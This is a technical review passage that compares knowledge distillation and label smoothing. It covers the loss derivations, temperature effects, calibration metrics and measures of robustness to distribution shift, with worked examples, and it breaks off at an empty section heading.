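# Knowledge distillation, label smoothing and robustness to distribution shift

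## Background: soft targets, overconfidence and distribution shift

Knowledge distillation trains one classifier, the student, on the class probabilities that another classifier, the teacher, produces. Engineers mostly use it to train a small neural network to nearly the accuracy of a large one. Label smoothing, a simpler technique, takes a little probability away from the annotated class of each training example and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Both methods replace hard labels, which give probability 1 to the annotated class and 0 to the rest, with soft targets, which spread probability over several classes.

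One influential explanation of distillation is that it works largely as label smoothing does, by limiting overconfidence. If so, distilled classifiers might also perform better on data unlike their training data, but whether they do depends a good deal on the metric.

### From logits to overconfidence

A neural network classifier computes one number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits of all $K$ classes into probabilities:

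$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy between the target $q$ and these probabilities, $H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. With a hard label, only the annotated class $y$ contributes, so the loss is $-\log p_y$.

This loss can also be written as $-z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$. The first term contributes $-q_k$ to the slope with respect to logit $z_k$ and the second contributes $p_k$, so the slope is $p_k - q_k$. For the annotated class this is $p_y - 1$, which is negative whenever $p_y$ is below 1. Gradient descent therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the others, even after the network classifies the example correctly. Raising $p_y$ from 0.9 to 0.99 doesn't change the prediction, but it cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The loss reaches zero only when the correct logit is infinitely far above the rest.

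Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) warned in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* that a network that learns to give full probability to every training label may not generalise, and that large gaps between logits make it harder for the network to adapt later in training.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. They followed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Later in training, its loss on test data rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%, which means its probabilities were overfitting even as its classifications improved. Guo and colleagues associate this with large model capacity and weak regularisation, but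 do not claim that either causes it. Regularisation is any constraint on training that discourages overfitting.

### Distillation and label smoothing

The modern form of distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The paper starts from the idea that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information. A good network will hardly ever mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot". Ratios like this show how the teacher generalises, and hard labels don't include them.

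The teacher's probabilities for incorrect classes are often too small to affect the student's training, so Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 8, 2 and −2. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005. At τ = 4 they are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The order is the same, but the probabilities for garbage truck and carrot are now large enough to affect training.

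The student's loss is a weighted average of two cross-entropies. With $\lambda$ for the weight on the teacher's term and a subscript τ for probabilities at the raised temperature, it is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,H(q, p) + \lambda\,\tau^2 H(p^t_\tau, p_\tau)$$

The first term compares the student's ordinary probabilities with the hard label. The second compares the student's softened probabilities with the teacher's, using the same temperature for both. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the first term.

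The factor $\tau^2$ keeps a change of temperature from changing the balance between the two terms. The slope of $H(p^t_\tau, p_\tau)$ with respect to a student logit is the difference between the two softened probabilities, divided by τ. *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2021) derives this step by step. At high temperatures, the difference also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/τ. Multiplying by $\tau^2$ cancels both effects. After training, the student runs at τ = 1.

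On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network with strong regularisation and with images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 test errors. A smaller network without regularisation made 146 errors when it was trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at τ = 20.

Their speech recognition experiment, reported under the heading "Soft Targets as Regularizers", bears more directly on regularisation. A network trained with hard labels on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy on test frames before it began to overfit. With soft targets on the same 3%, a network reached 57.0% without early stopping, compared with 58.9% for a network trained with hard labels on all the data. But the teacher that supplied the soft targets had trained on the full data set, so we cannot tell from this experiment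 whether the student gained from the softer targets or from what the teacher had learned on the other 97%.

Label smoothing has no teacher. Szegedy and colleagues proposed replacing the hard label with

$$q'_k = (1-\alpha)\,q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

which mixes it with the uniform distribution $u$ over all $K$ classes. In their experiments on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, α was 0.1. The annotated class then has a target of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. The loss now has its minimum at a finite gap between the correct logit and the others, namely the logarithm of 0.9001/0.0001, or about 9.1. Beyond that point, a larger gap raises the loss. The gain in accuracy was small but consistent, about 0.2 percentage points.

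The distillation loss has nearly the same form as the label smoothing loss, but it uses the teacher's probabilities in place of the uniform distribution. Label smoothing gives the garbage truck and the carrot exactly the same share of the extra probability, while a teacher can give them different shares.

### Entropy and calibration

Two quantities describe a classifier's confidence and are easily confused. The first, predictive entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how spread out the probabilities are and can be computed from the model's output alone. For the three-class example above, it is 0.018 at τ = 1 and 0.68 at τ = 4, in natural-log units, against a maximum of 1.10 when all three classes are equally likely.

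Calibration compares that output with the truth. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, as Guo and colleagues put it, 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

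$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.95 and gets 85 right, and another 100 at confidence 0.65 and gets 63 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.02, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.06.

Low entropy is thus not the same as overconfidence. A model that gives 0.99 to its chosen class and is right 99% of the time has very low entropy and no calibration error, while one that gives 0.6 and is right 40% of the time has fairly high entropy and is badly overconfident. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless, as when it ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies.

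ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. This matters more now than in 2017, when large image classifiers were usually overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer ImageNet models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Because ConvNeXt is already underconfident, softer outputs would make its calibration worse.

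Label smoothing helps when a model is overconfident. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, reduced the ECE of a CIFAR-100 classifier from 0.150 to 0.024 with α = 0.05. Temperature scaling, which divides an ordinary model's logits by a well-chosen constant after training, did about as well (0.021). These figures all come from test data that resemble the training data.

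### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution, $P$, and the test distribution, $Q$. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) divide it into two kinds in *OoD-Bench*. They assume that only some features of an input determine its label. The other features, such as colour or drawing style, cause the problems under distribution shift.

In a diversity shift, the test inputs have features that are absent from the training data. For example, a classifier trained to recognise dogs in photographs and paintings might be tested on cartoons of dogs. In a correlation shift, the features are familiar, but their relation to the label has changed. The standard example is Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour correlates with its label in training and the correlation reverses at test time.

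Ye and colleagues turn this into two measures. Write $z$ for a feature that does not determine the label, $S$ for the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two data sets, and $T$ for the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_S |P(z)-Q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}\,\sum_y |P(y|z)-Q(y|z)|\,dz$$

$D_{\mathrm{div}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ both lie between 0 and 1. If every training image is a photograph and every test image is a cartoon, the difference in style alone gives $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 1$. In a second example, digits have two possible labels, and half the digits are red and half green in both data sets. If the first label applies to 90% of red digits and 10% of green digits in training, but to 10% of red and 90% of green at test time, then $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 0$ and $D_{\mathrm{cor}} = 0.8$.

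*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, and treats diversity shift as a generalisation of the older idea of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the labels given the inputs do not. Ye and colleagues found that most algorithms designed for shifted data beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift, so a good result on cartoons is poor evidence that an algorithm will handle reversed colours.

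Two further terms describe deliberate changes to test images. An image corruption is a generic degradation such as fog, motion blur or sensor noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) standardised 15 types, each at five levels of severity. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to fool a specific classifier. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change too slight to notice.

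*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) generates adversarial images by moving every pixel a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of such images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a small limit on how much the image can change, whereas robustness to corruptions is an average over many kinds of degradation.

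### Four meanings of "robust"

Robustness to distribution shift most simply means accuracy on shifted data. It can also mean how little accuracy drops from the ordinary test set to the shifted one. These two measures can rank models differently, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) show in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two hypothetical models, one that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 percentage points while the first loses 5.

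Hendrycks and Dietterich found that error on corrupted images, averaged over corruption types, fell by about 23% from AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to the later ResNet-50. But error on clean images also fell, from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the drop in accuracy caused by corruption hardly improved.

Taori and colleagues' answer is effective robustness. They tested 204 ImageNet models and noticed that, for models without any special robustness training, accuracy on ordinary data predicts accuracy on naturally shifted data very closely. They fitted a curve β through those models and defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

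$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}(f)\bigr)$$

that is, its accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Most of the techniques they examined, including many designed for robustness, gave none on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, and even that did not always help. Since a technique can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, they also recommend checking that accuracy on the shifted data has actually gone up.

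The last meaning of robustness concerns confidence. As inputs drift away from the training data and accuracy falls, the entropy of a trustworthy model's predictions should rise to match. Ovadia and colleagues found that this mostly does not happen. Models that were well calibrated on ordinary test data became miscalibrated as the shift grew, and most methods still made confident, low-entropy predictions on images that belonged to none of the known classes. Hekler and colleagues' newer models are a partial exception, somewhat by accident. They start out underconfident, and shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which brings the two closer together.

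The invented numbers below illustrate how much these meanings can differ. Suppose that, across hard-label models of many sizes, each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with 1.5 extra points of accuracy under distribution shift. The undistilled baseline uses the same architecture and training data as the students, but only hard labels.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop (points) | Shifted accuracy predicted by the line | Effective robustness (points) | Mean confidence on shifted data |
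|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled baseline | 80% | 60% | 20 | 60% | 0 | 75% |
| Student A | 84% | 66% | 18 | 66% | 0 | 70% |
| Student B | 84% | 69% | 15 | 66% | +3 | 88% |

Student A is six points more accurate than the baseline on shifted data, and its accuracy drops less. But its effective robustness is zero, because any hard-label model with 84% ordinary accuracy would have done the same. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by only four points, compared with 15 for the baseline. Student B has positive effective robustness but the least trustworthy confidence of the three. A paper could correctly call either student "more robust", depending on the measure it used.

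### From regularisation to robustness

This background leads to two questions about distilled classifiers. The first is whether soft targets help mainly as a regulariser, a form of label smoothing that varies with the input, or mainly by passing on what a particular teacher has learned. The second is whether distilled classifiers are more robust to distribution shift than undistilled ones, and in what sense of "robust".

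Each step of the following inference needs its own evidence: soft targets regularise, regularised models generalise, so distilled models should be robust to distribution shift. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) states that softened teacher outputs reduce the student's overfitting by smoothing its output distribution, but it also notes that earlier explanations of distillation assumed training and test data came from the same distribution.

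Given the loss function, soft targets plausibly act as a regulariser, but distillation may do more than that. Müller and colleagues sensibly propose that distillation is worth the trouble only if the student does better than it would with label smoothing, which needs no teacher. If the two methods do equally well, the teacher's particular knowledge probably contributed little.

The claim that regularised models generalise is based mostly on tests with new examples drawn from $P$. The 0.2-point gain that Szegedy and colleagues reported on ImageNet was measured this way, so it is not evidence about performance on $Q$.

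The last step, from generalisation on $P$ to robustness on $Q$, is the weakest. Higher accuracy on $P$ usually brings higher accuracy on $Q$, but effective robustness by definition excludes that part of the gain. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution affects a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. If soft targets act like more training data from the same distribution, as the speech experiment might suggest, we should expect students to resemble Student A.

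Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested regularisers directly under shift. They trained 420 models on eight image tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of medical scanner, and compared ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, a penalty on low-entropy predictions, and label smoothing and the penalty together. For models trained from scratch, the combination gave the lowest calibration error on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks, before any correction after training. Label smoothing alone was not consistently enough to calibrate models well under shift. Better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on unshifted data, and accuracy was similar whichever loss they used.

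A distilled student could also be robust for a reason unrelated to regularisation. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a student can inherit part of the robustness of a teacher that was itself trained to be robust. Comparing a student with its undistilled baseline does not separate this effect from that of softer targets. Separating them requires at least a third model, which has the student's architecture but is trained with label smoothing instead of a teacher, and preferably a second teacher as well.

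## How the two loss functions compare

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, compared the two losses algebraically and concluded that distillation is label smoothing with a learned distribution in place of the uniform one. They wanted to explain why even badly trained teachers had improved their students. The equivalence is exact at a temperature of 1 but fails at the higher temperatures common in image classification, where the resemblance depends on whether the temperature applies to the student as well as the teacher.

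### The derivation

Label smoothing minimises the cross-entropy between the smoothed label $q' = (1-\alpha)q + \alpha u$ and the network's probabilities $p$. The target enters the cross-entropy only as a set of weights, so the loss splits into two parts:

$$H(q',p) = -\sum_k \bigl[(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha u_k\bigr]\log p_k = (1-\alpha)H(q,p) + \alpha H(u,p)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(a,b) = \sum_k a_k \log(a_k/b_k)$, measures how far a distribution $b$ is from a target $a$, and is zero only when the two are equal. It differs from the cross-entropy by the entropy of the target, so $H(u,p) = \mathrm{KL}(u,p) + H(u)$. Here $H(u)$ is just $\log K$, which training cannot change. Dropping it gives

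$$L_{LS} = (1-\alpha)H(q,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(u,p)$$

Yuan and colleagues write the distillation loss with the same letter α for the weight on the teacher's term (λ in the background section) and leave out the factor $\tau^2$:

$$L_{KD} = (1-\alpha)H(q,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p^t_\tau, p_\tau)$$

The teacher doesn't change while the student trains, so the entropy of its output is also a constant, and $H(p^t_\tau, p_\tau)$ can replace the KL divergence. At τ = 1 both cross-entropies contain the same student distribution $p$, and the two parts merge back into one:

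$$L_{KD} = (1-\alpha)H(q,p) + \alpha H(p^t,p) = H(\tilde q, p), \qquad \tilde q_k = (1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha p^t_k$$

This is the smoothed label with $p^t$ in place of $u$. Label smoothing is therefore distillation from what Yuan and colleagues call a virtual teacher, which gives every class the same probability and so is no more accurate than guessing (1% on CIFAR-100).

The merging step needs τ = 1. At any other temperature, the hard-label term contains $p$ and the teacher's term contains $p_\tau$, so no single target can replace both targets. The step also needs the teacher's distribution to come first in the KL divergence. Some methods for language models use the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p,p^t)$, so the derivation doesn't cover them.

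Still, distillation often uses τ = 1. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that most methods for distilling large language models, where the "classes" are the possible next words or word fragments, omit the temperature, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 on students of four sizes, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and got the best results at τ = 1 for every size.

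### A worked example

For a photograph of a BMW and the classes BMW, garbage truck and carrot, a teacher might output (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). With α = 0.5, the distillation target is half the hard label plus half the teacher's output, which is (0.85, 0.125, 0.025). Label smoothing with a weight of 0.225 also puts 0.85 on the BMW but splits the rest equally, giving (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a second teacher gave the BMW 0.98, the distillation target would put 0.99 on it instead of 0.85.

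| Training target | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot | Label smoothing weight with the same value for BMW | Entropy of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.53 |
| Distillation, teacher output (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.85 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.49 |
| Distillation, teacher output (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) | 0.99 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.015 | 0.06 |

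In general, distillation at τ = 1 takes as much probability from the annotated class as label smoothing with a weight of $\alpha K(1-p^t_y)/(K-1)$. This weight differs by a factor of 15 between the two teachers in the table. It can vary just as much between photographs for a single teacher, so the student gets heavy smoothing on some training examples and hardly any on others.

The targets also differ in how they treat the wrong classes. The best gap between two logits is again the logarithm of the ratio of their targets. Under label smoothing, the BMW's logit should exceed both others by 2.4. Under distillation from the less confident teacher, it should exceed the garbage truck's by 1.9 and the carrot's by 3.5. In *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this for the network's last layer. They show that label smoothing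 pushes all the wrong classes equally far away, while distillation arranges them in the order of the teacher's probabilities.

Tang and colleagues also point out that distillation changes the size of the gradient. If the student currently gives the BMW a probability of 0.60, the slope of the loss with respect to the BMW's logit is −0.40 with the hard label, −0.39 with the confident teacher and −0.25 with the less confident one. With label smoothing, it is −0.25 for every photograph of a BMW on which the student has reached 0.60. Distillation therefore gives more weight to examples on which the teacher is confident of the annotated class. Tang and colleagues liken this to curriculum learning, the practice of teaching a network easy examples first. With only two classes, the teacher has no wrong classes to rank against each other, so this reweighting is the main thing that distillation adds.

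A teacher can also be wrong. If it gives the garbage truck 0.70 and the BMW, which is the annotated class, 0.20, the target for the BMW at α = 0.5 is still 0.60. At α = 0.9 it is 0.28, against 0.63 for the garbage truck, so the student trains towards the wrong answer. Label smoothing cannot make a wrong class the main target, because the annotated class keeps the largest share for any α below 1.

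Researchers disagree about whether variation in the teacher's soft targets between examples is an advantage. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, think it is, because a typical picture of a class deserves more confidence than an ambiguous one, and label smoothing gives both the same target. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) treats the variation as a defect. It reports that at a fixed temperature the entropy of the soft targets varies widely, with many outliers, and takes this as a sign of ineffective smoothing. Some variation is desirable if it reflects how difficult the examples are, but a teacher that has overfitted its training data will be confident about nearly all of them.

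### What a high temperature does

Yuan and colleagues also claim that a higher temperature makes distillation more like label smoothing. This would help explain the benefit of weak teachers, since all teachers produce similar targets at a high enough temperature. The claim is correct about the targets. The background section's teacher, with logits 8, 2 and −2, gives the BMW a probability of 0.9975 at τ = 1, but at τ = 20 its output is (0.43, 0.32, 0.26), which is close to uniform.

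But standard distillation softens the student too. Tang and colleagues give the slope of the whole loss with respect to a student logit as

$$\frac{\partial L_{KD}}{\partial z_k} = (1-\alpha)(p_k - q_k) + \frac{\alpha}{\tau}\bigl(p_{\tau,k} - p^t_{\tau,k}\bigr)$$

or with $\alpha\tau$ in place of $\alpha/\tau$ if the loss includes the factor $\tau^2$. The teacher's term vanishes when the two softened distributions are equal. Since both use the same τ, that happens only when the student's logits equal the teacher's, apart from a constant added to every class. The ordinary probabilities are then equal as well. So a student that matched this teacher perfectly at τ = 20 would give the BMW 0.9975, even though the softened target was only 0.43. Raising a shared temperature doesn't make the ideal student any less confident.

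What the temperature does change is which errors count most while the student is still imperfect. Hinton and colleagues worked out the limit. When τ is large compared with the logits, $\exp(z_k/\tau)$ is approximately $1 + z_k/\tau$. If the logits of each model average zero, the softened probabilities become

$$p_{\tau,k} \approx \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(1 + \frac{z_k}{\tau}\Bigr), \qquad p^t_{\tau,k} \approx \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(1 + \frac{z^t_k}{\tau}\Bigr)$$

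Subtracting one from the other cancels the uniform part, $1/K$, and leaves $(z_k - z^t_k)/(K\tau)$. With the factor $\tau^2$, the slope of the teacher's term is

$$\tau\,(p_{\tau,k} - p^t_{\tau,k}) \approx \frac{z_k - z^t_k}{K}$$

This is the gradient of $\frac{1}{2K}\sum_k (z_k - z^t_k)^2$, the squared difference between the two sets of logits. In the limit, the uniform distribution cancels out and the student learns to copy the teacher's logits, an older technique called logit matching.

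The zero-average condition is easy to meet. Chen and colleagues argue that the two models' logits only need to start training with equal means, because the slopes across the classes always sum to zero. For four networks on CIFAR-100, the mean logit over 6,000 random seeds was always within 0.025 of zero.

Hinton and colleagues note that very negative logits affect the loss much less at lower temperatures. This may help, because ordinary training hardly constrains those logits and they can be noisy, or it may hurt, because they can carry useful information. In their MNIST experiments, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8, but students with only 30 units did best between 2.5 and 4. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) show that the loss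 approaches logit matching as τ rises and approaches matching the teacher's top label as τ falls towards 0. They found that closer logit matching generally went with better performance, and that minimising the squared difference between logits directly worked better still. That last result would be odd if high temperatures helped by imitating uniform smoothing, because the squared-difference loss contains no softened targets.

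Yuan and colleagues partly concede the point later in the same paper. They build an artificial teacher that assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to the correct class and divides the rest equally among the other classes, and they soften its output with a temperature of 20 or more. They say that this loss does not reduce to label smoothing for any choice of weights, because the temperature is far above 1.

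### Softening only the teacher

Zhang and Sabuncu apply the temperature to the teacher alone. The student's ordinary probabilities then appear in both terms, the two cross-entropies merge at any temperature, and the target is

$$\tilde q_k = (1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha p^t_{\tau,k}$$

As τ rises, $p^t_\tau$ approaches $u$ and the target approaches the smoothed label. For the BMW teacher with α = 0.5, the target is (0.88, 0.09, 0.03) at τ = 4 and (0.71, 0.16, 0.13) at τ = 20. Its limit is (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), which is ordinary label smoothing with α = 0.5. Yuan and colleagues are therefore right about high temperatures for this version of distillation.

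Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, found the exact difference between the two versions. Dividing logits by τ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. So

$$-\log p_{\tau,k} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_k + \log \sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}$$

Averaging this over the teacher's softened distribution, multiplying by τ and rearranging gives

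$$H(p^t_\tau, p) = \tau H(p^t_\tau, p_\tau) - (\tau - 1)\,H_{1/\tau}(p)$$

where $H_a(p) = \frac{1}{1-a}\log\sum_j p_j^a$ is the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy that also grows as the probabilities spread out. The left side is the teacher's term when only the teacher is softened. The right side is the standard term minus a multiple of the student's entropy. Since training minimises the loss, subtracting the entropy rewards the student for spreading its probabilities. This reward is the part that resembles label smoothing, and standard distillation at τ > 1 lacks it. At τ = 1 the extra term is zero and the two versions coincide.

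Zheng and Yang conclude that distillation at τ = 1 is label smoothing that adapts to each example, but that this does not hold at higher temperatures, when both models' outputs are softened. Their students had higher predictive entropy than the undistilled baseline at τ = 1 and lower entropy at τ = 4. The gradients offer a possible explanation for the lower entropy. When the student's logits are all still zero, the hard label pushes the BMW's logit up with a slope of 0.67, while the teacher's term at τ = 4, including the factor $\tau^2$, pushes it up with a slope of 1.73. The larger slope may take the student further towards a confident answer in a training run of fixed length.

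Papers are often unclear about which version they mean. *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (Aizawa and Hayashi, 2026) describes the choice of whether to soften the teacher, the student or both as historically ambiguous. Its method softens only the teacher and adjusts the teacher's temperature for each example, so that examples on which student and teacher differ widely can get softer targets. By the identity above, the strength of the entropy reward therefore also varies between examples.

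### Both methods as estimation with a prior

Zhang and Sabuncu link the methods in another way, using Bayesian statistics. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation also uses a prior distribution, which specifies in advance which answers are plausible, and finds the parameters that best balance the prior and the labels.

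Here the unknown quantity is the vector of class probabilities for one training example. A standard prior for such vectors is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{a_k - 1}$. Larger values of $a_k$ make it more likely that class $k$ has a high probability. Taking the negative logarithm of the prior and adding the usual loss for the label $y$ gives the quantity to minimise:

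$$-\log p_y - \sum_k (a_k - 1)\log p_k$$

If the prior is the same for every example and favours no class, with $a_k = 1 + \beta/K$, the sum becomes $\beta H(u,p)$ and the total is $H(q,p) + \beta H(u,p)$. Dividing by $1+\beta$ gives label smoothing with $\alpha = \beta/(1+\beta)$. If each example instead has its own prior, $a_k = 1 + \beta p^t_k$, taken from the teacher's output for that example, the total is $H(q,p) + \beta H(p^t,p)$, which is distillation at τ = 1. Replacing $p^t$ with $p^t_\tau$ gives the version that softens only the teacher.

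The prior has the same effect as β additional labels for the example, divided among the classes. With α = 0.5, β is 1, so the less confident BMW teacher adds one label, split into 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Adding the real label gives (1.70, 0.25, 0.05), and dividing by 2 gives the target of (0.85, 0.125, 0.025). At the α of 0.1 that Szegedy and colleagues used on ImageNet, the uniform prior adds a ninth of a label.

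Zhang and Sabuncu's derivation gives the distillation loss with an additional weight on each example, because they set the Dirichlet parameters from the exponentials of the teacher's logits. They drop the weight in their experiments because it varies too little at useful temperatures to matter. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, use the teacher's probabilities directly, so the prior for each example peaks at the teacher's prediction. They then translate this into a prior over the student's parameters, which favours parameters whose predictions on the training inputs agree with the teacher's. The distillation loss equals the negative logarithm of the resulting posterior, up to a constant, so the usual distilled student is exactly the MAP estimate.

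This account makes it easier to see what a bad teacher does. Fang and colleagues describe such a teacher as a misspecified prior that pulls the student towards incorrect probabilities, and they suggest lowering its weight on inputs where it is unreliable. But the account is weak evidence that distillation works by smoothing, because almost any penalty added to a loss can be read as the logarithm of some prior, including the logit-matching penalty that standard distillation approaches at high temperature. The teacher's output is also an unusual prior, because the teacher has often learned from the same labels that the student then uses as data. Fang and colleagues warn that in self-distillation this can recycle early mistakes and reinforce overconfidence.

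### Sultan's objection

Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, accepts that the two losses have a similar form but denies that this makes them equivalent. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over K classes, so the term $\mathrm{KL}(u,p)$ always pulls the model towards less confident predictions. The teacher's output can have any entropy from zero up to that maximum, so $\mathrm{KL}(p^t,p)$ can raise or lower the student's entropy, depending on which model is more confident to begin with.

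For label smoothing, the claim holds at every small step of gradient descent on the logits. Such a step on $\mathrm{KL}(u,p)$ moves the logits in the direction $u - p$, and the entropy then changes in proportion to

$$\sum_k p_k^2\,\bigl(\log p_k + H(p)\bigr)$$

This is the covariance between $p_k$ and $\log p_k$ when $k$ is drawn from $p$. It is never negative because $\log p_k$ increases with $p_k$.

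Suppose a student being distilled currently outputs (0.80, 0.12, 0.08), which has an entropy of 0.64. Matching the less confident BMW teacher's output, with an entropy of 0.75, would make the student less confident, while matching the confident teacher's output, with an entropy of 0.11, would make it much more confident. The second case may well be more common, because a large teacher is often more confident than a small student trained on hard labels. Sultan found that distillation from a larger model lowered the student's entropy on four text classification tasks.

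The argument covers only the teacher's term, however, and the full loss at τ = 1 complicates it. A hard label has zero entropy, so mixing it with any teacher's output can only raise its entropy. Even the confident teacher's target in the table is therefore softer than the hard label it replaces. A network that fitted every training target exactly would be less confident on the training data with distillation than without it, whichever teacher it had.

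Sultan's effect occurs only when the student cannot fit each example separately. Suppose a student cannot tell apart a group of similar photographs, of which 70% are labelled BMW and 30% garbage truck. Trained on hard labels, it would predict 0.70 and 0.30, with an entropy of 0.61. If a teacher gives BMW 0.98 and garbage truck 0.02 on all of these photographs, and α = 0.5, the average target becomes 0.84 and 0.16, and the entropy falls to 0.44. Label smoothing would instead move the prediction closer to even. Small students that train for a few passes over the data are probably often unable to fit each example separately, so the objection is strong in practice.

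Sultan's objection is only to the claim that distillation is label smoothing with a uniform prior. Sultan considers Zhang and Sabuncu's claim, that distillation is "instance-specific" smoothing, fundamentally different. A trained network that sets the smoothing for each example brings new knowledge of the task into training, so it is in effect a teacher.

### What "a form of label smoothing" asserts

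When the temperature τ is 1, or at any temperature if only the teacher's outputs are softened, distillation trains the student on a weighted average of the hard label and another distribution, as label smoothing does. It therefore limits the student's confidence on each example in the same way, provided the teacher gives every class a nonzero probability.

Taken literally, the phrase can be true even if the two methods smooth by different amounts, spread the probability over different classes or move the student's confidence in opposite directions. It is false for standard distillation at high temperature.

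The formula for the mixed target cannot show where a gain in accuracy comes from, because it is the same whether $p^t$ comes from an excellent teacher, an untrained one or a random number generator. The claim that distillation is "a form of label smoothing" is empirical if it means that the teacher's particular probabilities hardly matter, and two recent comparisons count against it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found similar gains from the two methods on the full CIFAR training sets, but with only part of the data, label smoothing did not reproduce the benefit of distillation. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that distillation in language-model pretraining helps most on words that are hard to predict, while label smoothing should help most on easy ones. The paper calls this a definitive refutation, which is too strong, because it measured the benefit of distillation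 but only calculated that of label smoothing from a formula.

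## Statistical theory of soft targets, and what it leaves out about shifted data

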